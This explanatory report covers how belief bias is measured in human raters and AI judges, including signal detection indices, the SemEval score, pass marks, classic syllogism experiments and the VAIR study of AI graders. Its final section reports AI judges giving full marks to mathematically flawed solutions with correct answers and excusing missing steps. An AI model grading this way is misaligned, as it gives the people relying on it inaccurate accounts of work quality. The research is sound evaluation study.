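Subtracting acceptance rates makes sense only if a greater willingness to say "valid" raises both rates equally. On a graph of H against F, the points for one evaluator at different levels of willingness would lie on a straight line. Researchers can check this by asking how confident people are in each answer. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers gives one point, including the less confident ones gives another, and so on. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) reports that such tests have found curves instead of straight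 lines. When Dube and colleagues analysed their own data with signal detection models, belief changed only the criterion.

Heit and Rotello (2014) extended the criticism to all the traditional indices, including the validity and belief indices. Their simulations showed that analyses of these indices produce false positives more often than the usual 5% rate. For example, the validity index in the table above is 0.24 in one row and 0.38 in the other. Someone comparing two groups of raters who differed only in their criterion could find the same difference and conclude that one group reasoned better.

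Klauer and Kellen defended a different kind of model, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or fails to and guesses. Dube and colleagues had argued that such models predict straight lines, but Klauer and Kellen proposed a version that could produce curves. In this version, which fitted the data better than the signal detection model did, belief affected both reasoning and the readiness to say "valid". Dube and colleagues responded with simulations in which the new model fitted better only because it was more flexible. Trippas and colleagues have since found both patterns in people of different cognitive ability.

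This dispute matters when a developer interprets one person's answers. The simple formula for sensitivity assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which is often false. If s is the standard deviation of impressions from invalid arguments divided by that of impressions from valid ones, the more general formula is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)].

When s is 1, this is the same as d′, and the first rater's sensitivity is 0.76 for arguments with believable conclusions and 1.41 for those with unbelievable ones. When s is 0.8, the values are 0.95 and 1.27. When s is 0.6, they are 1.17 and 1.08, so the rater seems slightly better at judging arguments with believable conclusions. "Valid" and "invalid" answers alone can't show which value of s is right.

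Confidence ratings provide enough information to estimate s for each person. Trippas and colleagues asked 76 students to judge 64 syllogisms and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3. This gives six possible responses, from a confident "invalid" to a confident "valid". In 12 of their 228 attempts to estimate s, the student had used too few of the responses, so the researchers assumed that s was 1. An AI judge can give a probability that the argument is valid, which serves the same purpose as a confidence rating.

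For most screening, the validity and belief indices are still good enough. A developer usually wants to know how many more bad arguments a rater will accept when the conclusion is believable, which is a difference in acceptance rates. The criticism applies when the developer wants to know why the rater accepts more of them, or compares the reasoning skill of groups that differ in how readily they say "valid". Confidence ratings are worth collecting in those cases.

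### The SemEval score

The SemEval competition ranked AI systems by a single number that combines accuracy with a "content effect". SemEval described the ranking on its task page as a plain ratio of the two, which would be undefined for a system with no content effect. The formula given by Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, who took part, adds a logarithm:

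score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

The formula takes accuracy and content effect in percentage points. Kartáč and colleagues' system had an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21 on the English task. The formula gives about 39.1, which agrees with the 39.08 on the official leaderboard. If the same values were entered as fractions, 0.9529 and 0.0321, the result would be 0.92, and the content effect would barely lower the score.

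The content effect is the average of four differences in accuracy. Two compare believable with unbelievable conclusions, once for valid and once for invalid arguments. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, once for believable and once for unbelievable conclusions. The first rater's accuracy was 90% on valid believable arguments, 55% on valid unbelievable ones, 30% on invalid believable ones and 90% on invalid unbelievable ones. The differences are 35, 60, 60 and 35 points, so the content effect is 47.5 points and the score is about 13.6.

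The formula uses the absolute value of each difference, so the content effect has no sign. A third rater might treat unbelievable conclusions exactly as the first treats believable ones, and vice versa. This rater would accept 90% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 55% of those with believable ones. The belief index would be −0.475, which is extreme overcorrection, but the content effect would again be 47.5 and the score 13.6. A developer who saw only the content effect and the score couldn't tell whether to warn the rater against trusting their beliefs or against distrusting them.

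The content effect can also be large when the truth of the conclusion has no influence on a rater's answers. A rater who accepts 90% of valid arguments and 70% of invalid ones, whether the conclusion is true or false, has a belief index of 0. Their accuracy is 90% on valid arguments and 30% on invalid ones, so the four differences are 0, 0, 60 and 60, which average to a content effect of 30. SemEval included the last two differences to penalise a preference for one answer. A screening report would be clearer if it gave this preference and the belief index separately.

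Chance errors raise the content effect too, because absolute values cannot cancel out. For a system that is equally accurate on all four combinations, Kartáč and colleagues show that the expected content effect is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)),

where a is the system's accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of items per combination. The English test had 191 items, or about 48 per combination. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy should therefore get a content effect of about 2.3, which brings its score down to about 45. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect that chance would be unlikely to produce.

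The score is most sensitive near the top. On a set of 192 items, 48 per combination, a system that makes no mistakes scores 100. One mistake lowers the score to 58. But a system that makes four mistakes, one in each combination, has no content effect and scores 98. The ranking of the best systems therefore depends heavily on which combinations a few mistakes fall in.

### How precise the indices are

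The belief index keeps its sign, so chance errors don't push it in one direction, but it still varies. Its standard error is roughly how far the measured index tends to stray from the one the developer would get with unlimited items of the same kind. If p₁ to p₄ are the four acceptance rates and n is the number of items per combination, the standard error is

½ × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / n).

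For the first rater, the sum in square brackets is 0.6375. With 20 items per combination, the standard error is 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.65. With 4 items per combination and similar acceptance rates, the standard error would be 0.20 and the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.87. The shorter test could show that belief influences the rater, but it could hardly show whether the influence is slight or overwhelming. The validity index has the same standard error.

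Differences in sensitivity are much harder to measure. The first rater's two sensitivities differ by 0.65 (standard error about 0.68), while the two criteria differ by 1.48 (standard error about 0.34). This is strong evidence that belief moves this rater's cut-off, but almost no evidence that it changes their skill. The rater would have to judge almost 90 arguments per combination, or about 350 in all, for a sensitivity difference of 0.65 to reach twice its standard error. Few people would judge that many carefully, though an AI judge could.

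### Published reliabilities

Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences between its members. It depends on the test and the group. Suppose the true belief indices in a pool of raters have a standard deviation of 0.15. With a standard error of 0.09, the reliability is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.09²), or about 0.74. With a standard error of 0.20, it is 0.36, and most of the variation in scores is noise.

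Published results for belief bias vary widely. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) analysed the answers of 157 French students to four pairs of syllogisms, each with one congruent and one conflict item. Students got a point for each pair in which they judged the congruent item correctly and the conflict item wrongly. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, was −0.15. A negative alpha means that the students' totals varied less than they would have if answers to different pairs were unrelated, so the scores could not usefully rank the students.

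Berthet took the syllogisms from Teovanović and colleagues (2015), who he reports found an alpha above 0.70. He deliberately shortened the tests, and the smaller number of items may explain part of the drop in alpha. But the participants also differed, and he did not investigate further.

The scoring method probably didn't help. A student who tossed a coin for every item would have a one in four chance of a point on each pair and so would average 1 point out of 4. The students averaged 1.5. The method also gives zero to a student who judges both items in a pair correctly, and to one who gets only the conflict item right, so it can't detect overcorrection.

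A belief index is also a difference between two scores, and such differences are often less reliable than the scores themselves. Suppose that acceptance of believable arguments and acceptance of unbelievable ones each have a reliability of 0.8 and vary equally between people. If the correlation between them is r, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − r) / (1 − r). Some people say "valid" more often than others whatever the conclusion, which raises r. If r is 0.6, the reliability of the difference is only 0.5, because subtraction removes the variation the two scores share, which mostly reflects real differences between people, and keeps the random errors of both. If r is 0, the difference is as reliable as the two scores.

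Belief bias can be common even when reliability is low. If every rater in a pool had a true belief index of 0.4, a long test would measure that accurately, but its reliability would be zero because the raters would not differ. The developer would then do better to train everyone or change the task than to screen.

### Repeated runs of an AI judge

An AI judge may give different verdicts on the same argument from one run to the next. If its verdict changes when the developer replaces "mammals" with "fish" in the whale argument, the cause may be belief or this variation between runs.

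Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured these random changes directly. They tested seven ordinary AI judges, which write out their verdicts, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Each judge chose the better of two responses, then chose again after the prompt was edited, usually by changing an irrelevant detail. They also sent each original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change after the edit minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated.

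Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 12% of its verdicts when the prompt included a note about what one of the two assistants liked to eat. But it changed about 9% when the prompt stayed the same, so the note accounts for only about 3 points. Subtracting these chance changes also affected how the two kinds of judge compared. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median ordinary judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests before the subtraction but in only three after it, because the ordinary judges' verdicts varied more by chance.

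The excess can understate a bias. Suppose a detail would reverse 20% of a judge's verdicts and chance would independently reverse 10%. In 2% of cases the two reversals cancel, leaving the verdict unchanged. So 26% of verdicts change, and the excess over the 10% chance rate is 16 points instead of 20. Lukassen and colleagues accept this because the measure does not overstate a bias, as long as chance affects both kinds of prompt equally.

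On a crossed set, a developer can compare two versions of an argument that share a pattern but have different conclusions. Random changes in a judge's verdicts go both ways, so they tend to cancel out in the belief index, but they also shrink it. If a judge randomly reverses one verdict in ten, an underlying belief index of 0.50 will come out at about 0.40. The lower figure is the right one for a judge that will grade each argument once. If the judge will vote over several runs, the developer should score the majority verdicts, because voting removes random errors and leaves the bias.

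The excess can reveal a bias that doesn't show up in the belief index. A judge might follow belief on questions about animals and overcorrect on questions about medicine, so that its overall belief index is zero. Its verdicts would still change more often between the believable and unbelievable versions of an argument than between repetitions of the same version.

Repeating identical prompts can make a judge look more consistent than it is. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one of the two sets of questions, but when Lukassen and colleagues changed the layout of the same text, about 5% of the models' verdicts changed. A developer should therefore also repeat each argument with harmless changes of wording or layout. More arguments are needed too, because running 16 items a hundred times measures precisely how the judge treats those items but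 not how it treats others.

### Setting pass marks

A screening set needs a minimum for the validity index and a separate limit on the belief index. A rater who answers by tossing a coin has a belief index near zero, so a low belief index alone doesn't show reasoning skill. A combined score could let high accuracy make up for a strong bias. For example, a developer might require a validity index of at least 0.5 and a belief index between −0.2 and 0.2. The first rater fails both requirements, with a validity index of 0.325 and a belief index of 0.475.

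The two indices also limit each other. Their sum equals the share of valid believable arguments accepted minus the share of invalid unbelievable ones accepted, so it cannot exceed 1. For the first rater, it is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. An evaluator with a validity index of 0.8, or 90% accuracy, can't have a belief index above 0.2 or, for a similar reason, below −0.2. If the minimum validity index is set that high, the limit on the belief index makes no difference. A strong AI judge will therefore have a small belief index on easy items, however much belief might sway it on hard ones. To learn about its bias, the developer needs items hard enough that the judge gets some wrong.

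Measurement error makes it risky to apply the limits exactly. Suppose the developer wants to exclude evaluators whose true belief index is above 0.2, and the standard error is 0.09. If the cutoff is also 0.2, a rater at the limit passes or fails by chance. If the developer rejects only raters who measure above 0.35, a rater at the limit has a 5% chance of rejection, but one with a true index of 0.35 is admitted half the time. If the developer instead admits only raters who measure between −0.05 and 0.05, a rater at the limit has about a 5% chance of admission, but about half of all unbiased raters fail. Cutting the margin between limit and cutoff from 0.15 to 0.05 would take nine times as many items, or about 180 per combination.

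A developer can estimate in advance how many wrong decisions of each kind to expect. Suppose 200 people apply, 150 with a true belief index of 0.1 and 50 with an index of 0.4, and the developer rejects anyone who measures above 0.25.

| | 20 items per combination | 4 items per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people rejected, out of 150 | 7 | 34 |
| Biased people admitted, out of 50 | 2 | 11 |

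Nearly half of the people the short test rejects are suitable. Moving the cutoff to reject fewer suitable people means accepting more unsuitable ones, while adding items reduces both kinds of mistake.

Admitting a biased AI judge is worse than admitting a biased person, because the AI judge may grade everything, while the person is one rater among many and later checks may catch the problem. Rejecting a suitable person is also unfair to them and means recruiting someone else. Extra items cost little for an AI judge, so the developer can require the whole 95% interval for its belief index to lie within the limits. With 200 items per combination, the interval extends about 0.05 either side, so a judge with a measured index of 0.14 would pass and one with 0.17 would have to take more items.

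Lukassen and colleagues reverse the burden of proof, calling a judge biased only when the whole 95% interval for its excess lies above 0.05, or 5 verdicts in 100. They describe this margin as a judgment call and also report results for 0.02 and 0.10. Their rule is sensible for a research claim because it guards against calling a judge biased on weak evidence, but as an entry test it would favour noisy judges. Solar Decide, one of the typed decision models, had the fewest proven biases of the eight, but it changed about one verdict in ten on repetition, and seven of its twelve results were too uncertain to classify.

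When a human candidate scores close to a limit, the developer can give them a set of new items and combine the two results. Letting candidates retake the test until they pass would defeat its purpose. With 4 items per combination, a person whose true belief index is 0.4 has about a 23% chance of scoring below 0.25 on one attempt, and about a 54% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

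## How belief changes people's judgments of validity

Psychologists have measured belief bias since the 1920s, but many of the early experiments used badly worded problems or found only weak effects. The crossed design became popular after Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used it in the three experiments of *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*.

In the first experiment, 24 students in England each judged four arguments, one from each combination of validity and belief. The researchers embedded each argument in a passage of about 80 words that read like a newspaper article, and told the students to assume that everything in it was true. Two of the arguments about smoking had the same premises: "No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive." It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Most people believe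 the other conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
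| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Belief affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. In the first experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and by 84 for invalid ones. The other two experiments showed the same pattern, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the third. The belief index was larger than the validity index in all three experiments (0.65 against 0.19 in the first), so these students' answers depended more on whether the conclusion was believable than on whether the argument was valid.

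False premises probably don't explain why the students rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. On all four topics, including cigarettes, the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion had exactly the same premises as the invalid argument with the believable one. If the premises had put students off, they would have rejected both kinds, but they accepted the invalid arguments 92% of the time and the valid ones 46% of the time.

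In the second experiment, some students saw the premises without the rest of the passage, and the bias was about as strong. This suggests that the newspaper style had not simply distracted people from the logic. But the passages still stated every premise a reader needed, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary arguments with missing premises. For the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that students should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage alone. Students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

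In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted one of these arguments, 9 also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. A student's answer to one conflict item therefore barely predicted their answer to the other, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test individuals. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person, and that people do not divide neatly into those who follow logic and those who follow belief.

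### Four explanations and what they predict

Psychologists have proposed many explanations for these results. Four of them make useful predictions about how a biased rater will answer a screening item.

| Explanation | What the person does | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | Accepts believable conclusions without checking the argument, and checks it only when the conclusion is unbelievable | Accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion is believable |
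| Search for counterexamples | Imagines one situation that fits the premises, and looks for others only if the conclusion is unbelievable | Accepts many invalid arguments with believable conclusions; belief hardly affects valid ones |
| Shifted criterion | Reasons equally well about every argument, but needs less convincing when the conclusion is believable | Accepts more arguments of both kinds when the conclusion is believable; sensitivity stays the same |
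| Felt strength | Finds any argument more convincing when the conclusion is believable | The same as for a shifted criterion |

Selective scrutiny fits the first experiment perfectly, since students accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. It fits the other two less well, because even when the conclusion was believable, students accepted valid arguments 20 and 24 percentage points more often than invalid ones, so at least some of them must have checked the reasoning.

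Evans and colleagues also asked some students to think aloud. If selective scrutiny were right, students should have talked about the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They mentioned only the conclusion in 43% of cases when it was believable and in 38% when it was unbelievable, a difference far too small to explain the results. Stupple and Ball (2008) report further evidence against selective scrutiny in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*. They found more belief bias on complex problems, which they say counts against a model in which people consult their beliefs before they reason.

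Response times have not settled whether people scrutinize an argument more when they disbelieve its conclusion. Robison and Unsworth (2017), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, timed two samples of American students. The first sample spent more time per syllable when the conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable, about 50% more for valid arguments and about twice as much for invalid ones. Selective scrutiny would predict this. But students in the second sample answered invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions faster than any other kind.

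The search for counterexamples explains why belief affects judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. People are more likely to find an invalid argument's counterexample if an unbelievable conclusion makes them look for one. A valid argument has no counterexample, so looking for one should not make people less likely to accept it. Yet an unbelievable conclusion lowered acceptance of valid arguments by 24 to 46 points in the 1983 experiments, so something else must have contributed, such as a general reluctance to accept unbelievable conclusions.

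Another possible explanation for why belief matters more when arguments are invalid is that people misunderstand what "follows" means. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this "misinterpreted necessity" in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. When the premises allow a conclusion but do not guarantee it, people who misunderstand the rule may think "valid" and "invalid" are both acceptable answers and go with their beliefs.

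The other explanation is that the materials were unbalanced. People who rated the 1983 conclusions beforehand put the believable ones near the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. Believable conclusions may therefore have done more to make people accept invalid arguments than unbelievable conclusions did to make them reject valid ones. Evans and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, though they preferred both to selective scrutiny. A developer can rule out the second by choosing believable conclusions that raters believe as strongly as they disbelieve the unbelievable ones.

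### Does belief affect the reasoning or only the answer?

If people look for counterexamples only when they dislike a conclusion, they should be better at telling valid from invalid arguments when conclusions are unbelievable. If belief only shifts their criterion for calling an argument valid, they should be equally good at telling them apart whether or not the conclusions are believable. Dube and colleagues reported the second pattern, but they pooled many people's answers, which can distort the result.

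*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem. It combined data from 22 studies in which 993 people judged syllogisms and rated their confidence. Its statistical model made separate estimates for each person, argument pattern and study, and used what they had in common to make those estimates more stable. On average, belief did not change how well people told valid from invalid arguments. This sensitivity averaged 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the 95% intervals almost completely overlapped. The data made it about seven times more probable than before that the true difference was practically zero.

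In the meta-analysis, impressions of valid and invalid arguments were almost equally spread out, as the simple formula for sensitivity requires. The spread for valid arguments was only 6% to 9% larger, with no clear evidence of any difference. When the researchers ignored differences between people and between arguments, the gap for unbelievable conclusions rose to 21%, which earlier analysts could have mistaken for a real feature of reasoning. Developers can therefore usually estimate sensitivity without confidence ratings. An exception is a test that most people find very easy, because the equal-spread assumption seemed to fail in the one study with near-perfect scores.

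Equal sensitivity does not prove that belief shifts the criterion, because a change in how strong the arguments feel would produce the same answers. In the simplest signal detection model, the probability that a person accepts an argument is Φ(m − k), where m is how strong such arguments feel on average, k is the person's criterion, and Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve. If m and k are both 1, the person accepts 50% of these arguments. Raising m to 1.5 increases this to 69%, and so does lowering k to 0.5. Trippas and colleagues therefore decline to call the effect in their meta-analysis a shift in the criterion.

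Telling raters to apply the same standard to every argument might correct those who knowingly demand less from arguments for believable conclusions, but raters who find those arguments more convincing may think they are already following that instruction.

*A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* describes two experiments meant to separate the explanations. Some people judged arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions, while others saw only one kind. Belief had the same effect either way, which the researchers took as support for the view that belief shifts the criterion. This evidence seems fairly weak, though, because the effect would also be the same if a believable conclusion made an argument feel stronger by a fixed amount.

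In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) removed the criterion from the task by showing people two syllogisms and asking which one was valid. A general willingness to say "valid" does not help, because people have to pick exactly one. If both conclusions are equally believable, any extra strength they lend to the arguments also cancels out. In the first two experiments, where people could see both syllogisms in full, belief had no detectable effect.

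In the third experiment, people could view only one set of premises at a time, and they judged more accurately when the conclusions were unbelievable. Two further experiments confirmed this. Neither a shifted criterion nor a uniform change in how strong the arguments felt explains the result, so belief can affect the reasoning itself. It is less clear why belief affected accuracy only when people saw the premises separately. Perhaps seeing both arguments together led people to compare their patterns, as they would with two of the whale arguments side by side.

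The screening task should therefore match the job. Human raters in AI training often compare two responses, but some grade one at a time. A rater who shows no belief bias when comparing two short arguments might still show it when grading a single one, or when the two responses are too long to see together.

### Who resists belief

The meta-analysis average hides a difference between people. For one of the 22 studies, the researchers had scores from 182 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three questions with tempting wrong answers. In a version of one question, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and people must work out how many days 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. Many say 5, but each worker takes 100 days to make one widget, so the answer is 100. The researchers compared people who got at least one question right with those who got none right.

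| | Sensitivity, believable conclusions | Sensitivity, unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one question right (111 people) | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| No questions right (71 people) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

These figures correspond to about 68% and 75% correct in the top row, and 61% and 60% in the bottom row, for someone with no bias towards answering "valid" or "invalid". The more reflective people reasoned better about conclusions they disbelieved, as expected if disbelief prompts a search for counterexamples. The others did only slightly better than chance, and belief made no clear difference to how well they reasoned.

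Trippas and colleagues suggest that the effects in such groups could cancel out when researchers average over everybody. That can only be part of the explanation, because the small reversal in the bottom row is far too weak to cancel the difference in the top row. The kind of task probably matters too. *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The effect also disappeared under time pressure and among people with low cognitive capacity. People who are rushed, or who find the task too hard, may never start searching for counterexamples, because the search takes time and effort.

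Belief affects able people more in one respect, because their reasoning improves when they dislike the conclusion. But the reflective people in the table also reasoned better than the others when the conclusion was believable, so these findings don't show that able people are more biased. A developer who rejected every rater whose skill varied with belief could turn away some of the best reasoners.

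Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, seems to help people reason in general more than it helps them set aside their beliefs. Robison and Unsworth measured it in 157 students, for example by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. The students then judged 16 syllogisms. Those with better working memory got more right overall (a correlation of 0.23), but belief affected their accuracy about as much as it affected everyone else's (correlations of −0.07 for valid arguments and −0.06 for invalid ones). A second experiment with 122 students gave similar results.

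With only four arguments per combination, noise makes correlations look smaller. If the reliability was 0.36, as in the earlier example of a short test, a true correlation of −0.3 would show up as about −0.18 or weaker. With 157 students, the 95% confidence interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.22 to 0.09. These experiments make a strong link between working memory and resistance to belief unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

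Some earlier studies did find a link, but Robison and Unsworth point out weaknesses in several of them. Stanovich and West (1998) found that people with higher cognitive ability did better on conflict items, but they used only conflict items. They needed a comparison with congruent items, because someone who reasons well will do better on conflict items even if belief affects them as much as anyone else. In *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Quayle and Ball (2000) explained belief bias by the demands that different problems make on working memory. According to Robison and Unsworth, Quayle and Ball's experiment on individual differences had only 32 participants, and the link appeared for memory of locations but not of words.

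Intelligence and enjoyment of hard thinking may affect these judgments differently. *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) used arguments of the form "A is larger than B, and B is larger than C, so A is larger than C", and asked people either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. People who enjoyed demanding thinking coped better with conflict between validity and believability when they had to judge validity. More intelligent people coped worse with this conflict when judging believability. Schubert and colleagues think these people worked out the logic so quickly that it interfered with their judgments of believability.

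This suggests that for some people the logical answer may be the first impression, although psychologists have often assumed that following logic means suppressing a first impression. Interviewing raters about how they think, or giving them a questionnaire about thinking style, is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on all four combinations of validity and conclusion truth.

### Why raters with the same score may need different remedies

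Suppose that two raters each judge 50 arguments from every combination and accept the following numbers.

| | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 42 | 25 | 25 | 8 |
| Ben | 37 | 30 | 30 | 3 |

Anna and Ben both have an accuracy of 67%, a validity index of 0.34 and a belief index of 0.34. But Anna's sensitivity is about 1.0 whether or not she believes the conclusion, while Ben's is 0.4 when he believes it and 1.8 when he doesn't. With this many arguments, the difference between Ben's two figures has a standard error of about 0.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

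Anna can tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not their conclusions are believable, but she too readily accepts arguments with believable conclusions. The developer could ask how confident she is in each answer, and count her as accepting one of these arguments only when she is very confident. This would remove much of the bias without changing how she reasons.

Stricter limits would do little for Ben, because he barely distinguishes valid from invalid arguments when he believes the conclusion. He finds the flaws in arguments for conclusions he dislikes, so he seems to have the skill but not use it when he believes the conclusion. The developer could make him describe a possible counterexample before he accepts any argument, however obvious the conclusion seems. None of the experiments above tested this remedy or stricter limits. A rater who thinks "follows" means "could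 be true" would need only a clearer question and a few worked examples.

Short tests can't support such a diagnosis, so for most human raters the developer will need a remedy that is easy to apply and does no harm if the diagnosis is wrong, such as asking everyone for a counterexample.

### Judging arguments in groups

Another possible remedy is to let raters discuss each argument before they decide. Groups do much better than individuals on some other logic problems. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) tested whether discussion also reduces belief bias. Their first study used eight syllogisms, two for each combination of validity and conclusion truth. 119 Argentine students judged them alone, while another 120 worked in groups of three to five and had to agree on each answer.

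| | Students alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| All eight arguments, average correct | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| Valid, believable (out of 2) | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Valid, unbelievable (out of 2) | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Invalid, believable (out of 2) | 1.22 | 0.99 |

Groups did better overall than students working alone because they accepted more of the valid arguments. They did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and about the same on invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. This was partly because groups were more willing to accept arguments in general, judging 56% of them valid, compared with 47% for students working alone. But groups also had a higher validity index (0.52 against 0.43), so discussion seems to have improved their reasoning too. Their belief index was no lower.

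The statistical tests counted each of the 120 group members separately, although members of the same group had given the same answers. Each group had three to five students, so there were only 24 to 40 groups, and the differences are less certain than the published significance levels imply.

In a second study, 115 students judged the same arguments alone, then in groups, then alone again. Groups again did better on valid arguments but not on invalid ones. Students kept some of the benefit when they worked alone afterwards. Of the two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, they judged an average of 1.70 correctly, compared with 1.33 before the discussion. Familiarity may account for some of this improvement, since they were seeing the arguments for the third time.

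Massolo and colleagues suggest that when everyone in a group believes a conclusion, they all look for a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are both true. Such a situation often exists even when the argument is invalid, and several people are more likely than one to find it. The group needs someone to look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A developer who uses panels of raters could give one member that job and record each member's verdict before the discussion starts.

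## How a correct answer changes an AI judge's verdict

AI judges often pass a flawed mathematical solution if its final answer is correct. To measure how often, Sun and colleagues built a set of 1,001 such solutions, called VAIR for "Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning", where a "valid answer" means a correct one. They took problems with known good solutions and altered either the problem or the solution in one of four ways to make the reasoning invalid, without changing the final answer.

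| Flaw | What the researchers did | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the problem, but kept the solution that relies on it | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Deleted a step that the solution needs | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a language model assert the correct answer in academic language without deriving it | 256 |

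The problems ranged from school word problems to competition mathematics. Nine AI models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. The researchers counted any lower grade as catching the flaw, even if the model took off marks for the wrong reason. For comparison, the models graded 861 good solutions with correct answers and 861 flawed solutions with wrong answers.

### What models and people caught

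Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they caught far fewer of the flaws behind correct answers.

| Evaluator | Flawed solutions with correct answers that got less than full marks |
|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People (school-level problems only) | 74.5% |

Claude Fable 5 did best, but it still gave full marks to one in six flawed solutions. GPT 6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, must therefore have given full marks to at least one in six. It also withheld full marks from 9.5% of the good solutions, more than any other model, so it was not a lenient grader in general.

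Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults online. Each attempted three school-level problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 83.1% of the good solutions, 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, and 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers.

The researchers emphasise the drop from solving to grading, which was 6.3 points for people and at least 43 for GPT-5. But people's drop is small partly because they solved fewer problems. A more useful measure for choosing a judge is how much a correct answer raises the chance that an evaluator accepts flawed reasoning. People accepted 25.5% of the flawed solutions when the answer was correct and 19.7% when it was wrong, a difference of about 6 points. The difference was at least 14 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 45 for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 accepted fewer flawed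 solutions than people did, even though the answer influenced it more and the problems it graded were harder on average.

These differences may overstate the effect of the answer, because the two sets contain different kinds of flaw. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions with wrong answers and put in ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong formula, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. To check whether writing style gave these solutions away, Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 new ones that imitated the good solutions. Five models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them, which rules out style as the main explanation but leaves open whether the models caught them because the flaws were easier to spot.

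Among the flawed solutions with correct answers, models caught most of the circular reasoning, but many had trouble with shuffled steps and all did badly on missing steps. People also did badly on missing steps, scoring close to chance.

People spent less time grading solutions than solving problems. The models, however, wrote more when they graded these flawed solutions than when they solved the problems themselves, so lack of effort doesn't explain the models' failures.

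### Solving the problem instead of checking the solution

Sun and colleagues think the AI graders work out the answer themselves, see that the solution's answer matches, and then overlook or excuse the flaw. They used another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to sort the graders' written reasoning by whether the grader solved the problem first or went through the solution line by line, and by whether it missed, excused or penalised the flaw. On flawed solutions with correct answers, the graders often solved the problem first, and often missed or excused the flaw.

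In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he travels between the stops. In the flawed solution, he has 60 − 20 = 40 miles left after the first stop, "so" he travelled 25 miles between stops. The answer is correct, but the solution leaves out the step of subtracting the last 15 miles. DeepSeek R1 wrote in its reasoning that the solution did not mention the 15 miles but that the student must have used them "internally", and it gave full marks.

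In another case, the steps for calculating how long someone watched a television show were in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 first noted that the final answer was correct, then recalculated each day's hours. It called the order "not ideal" and also gave full marks.
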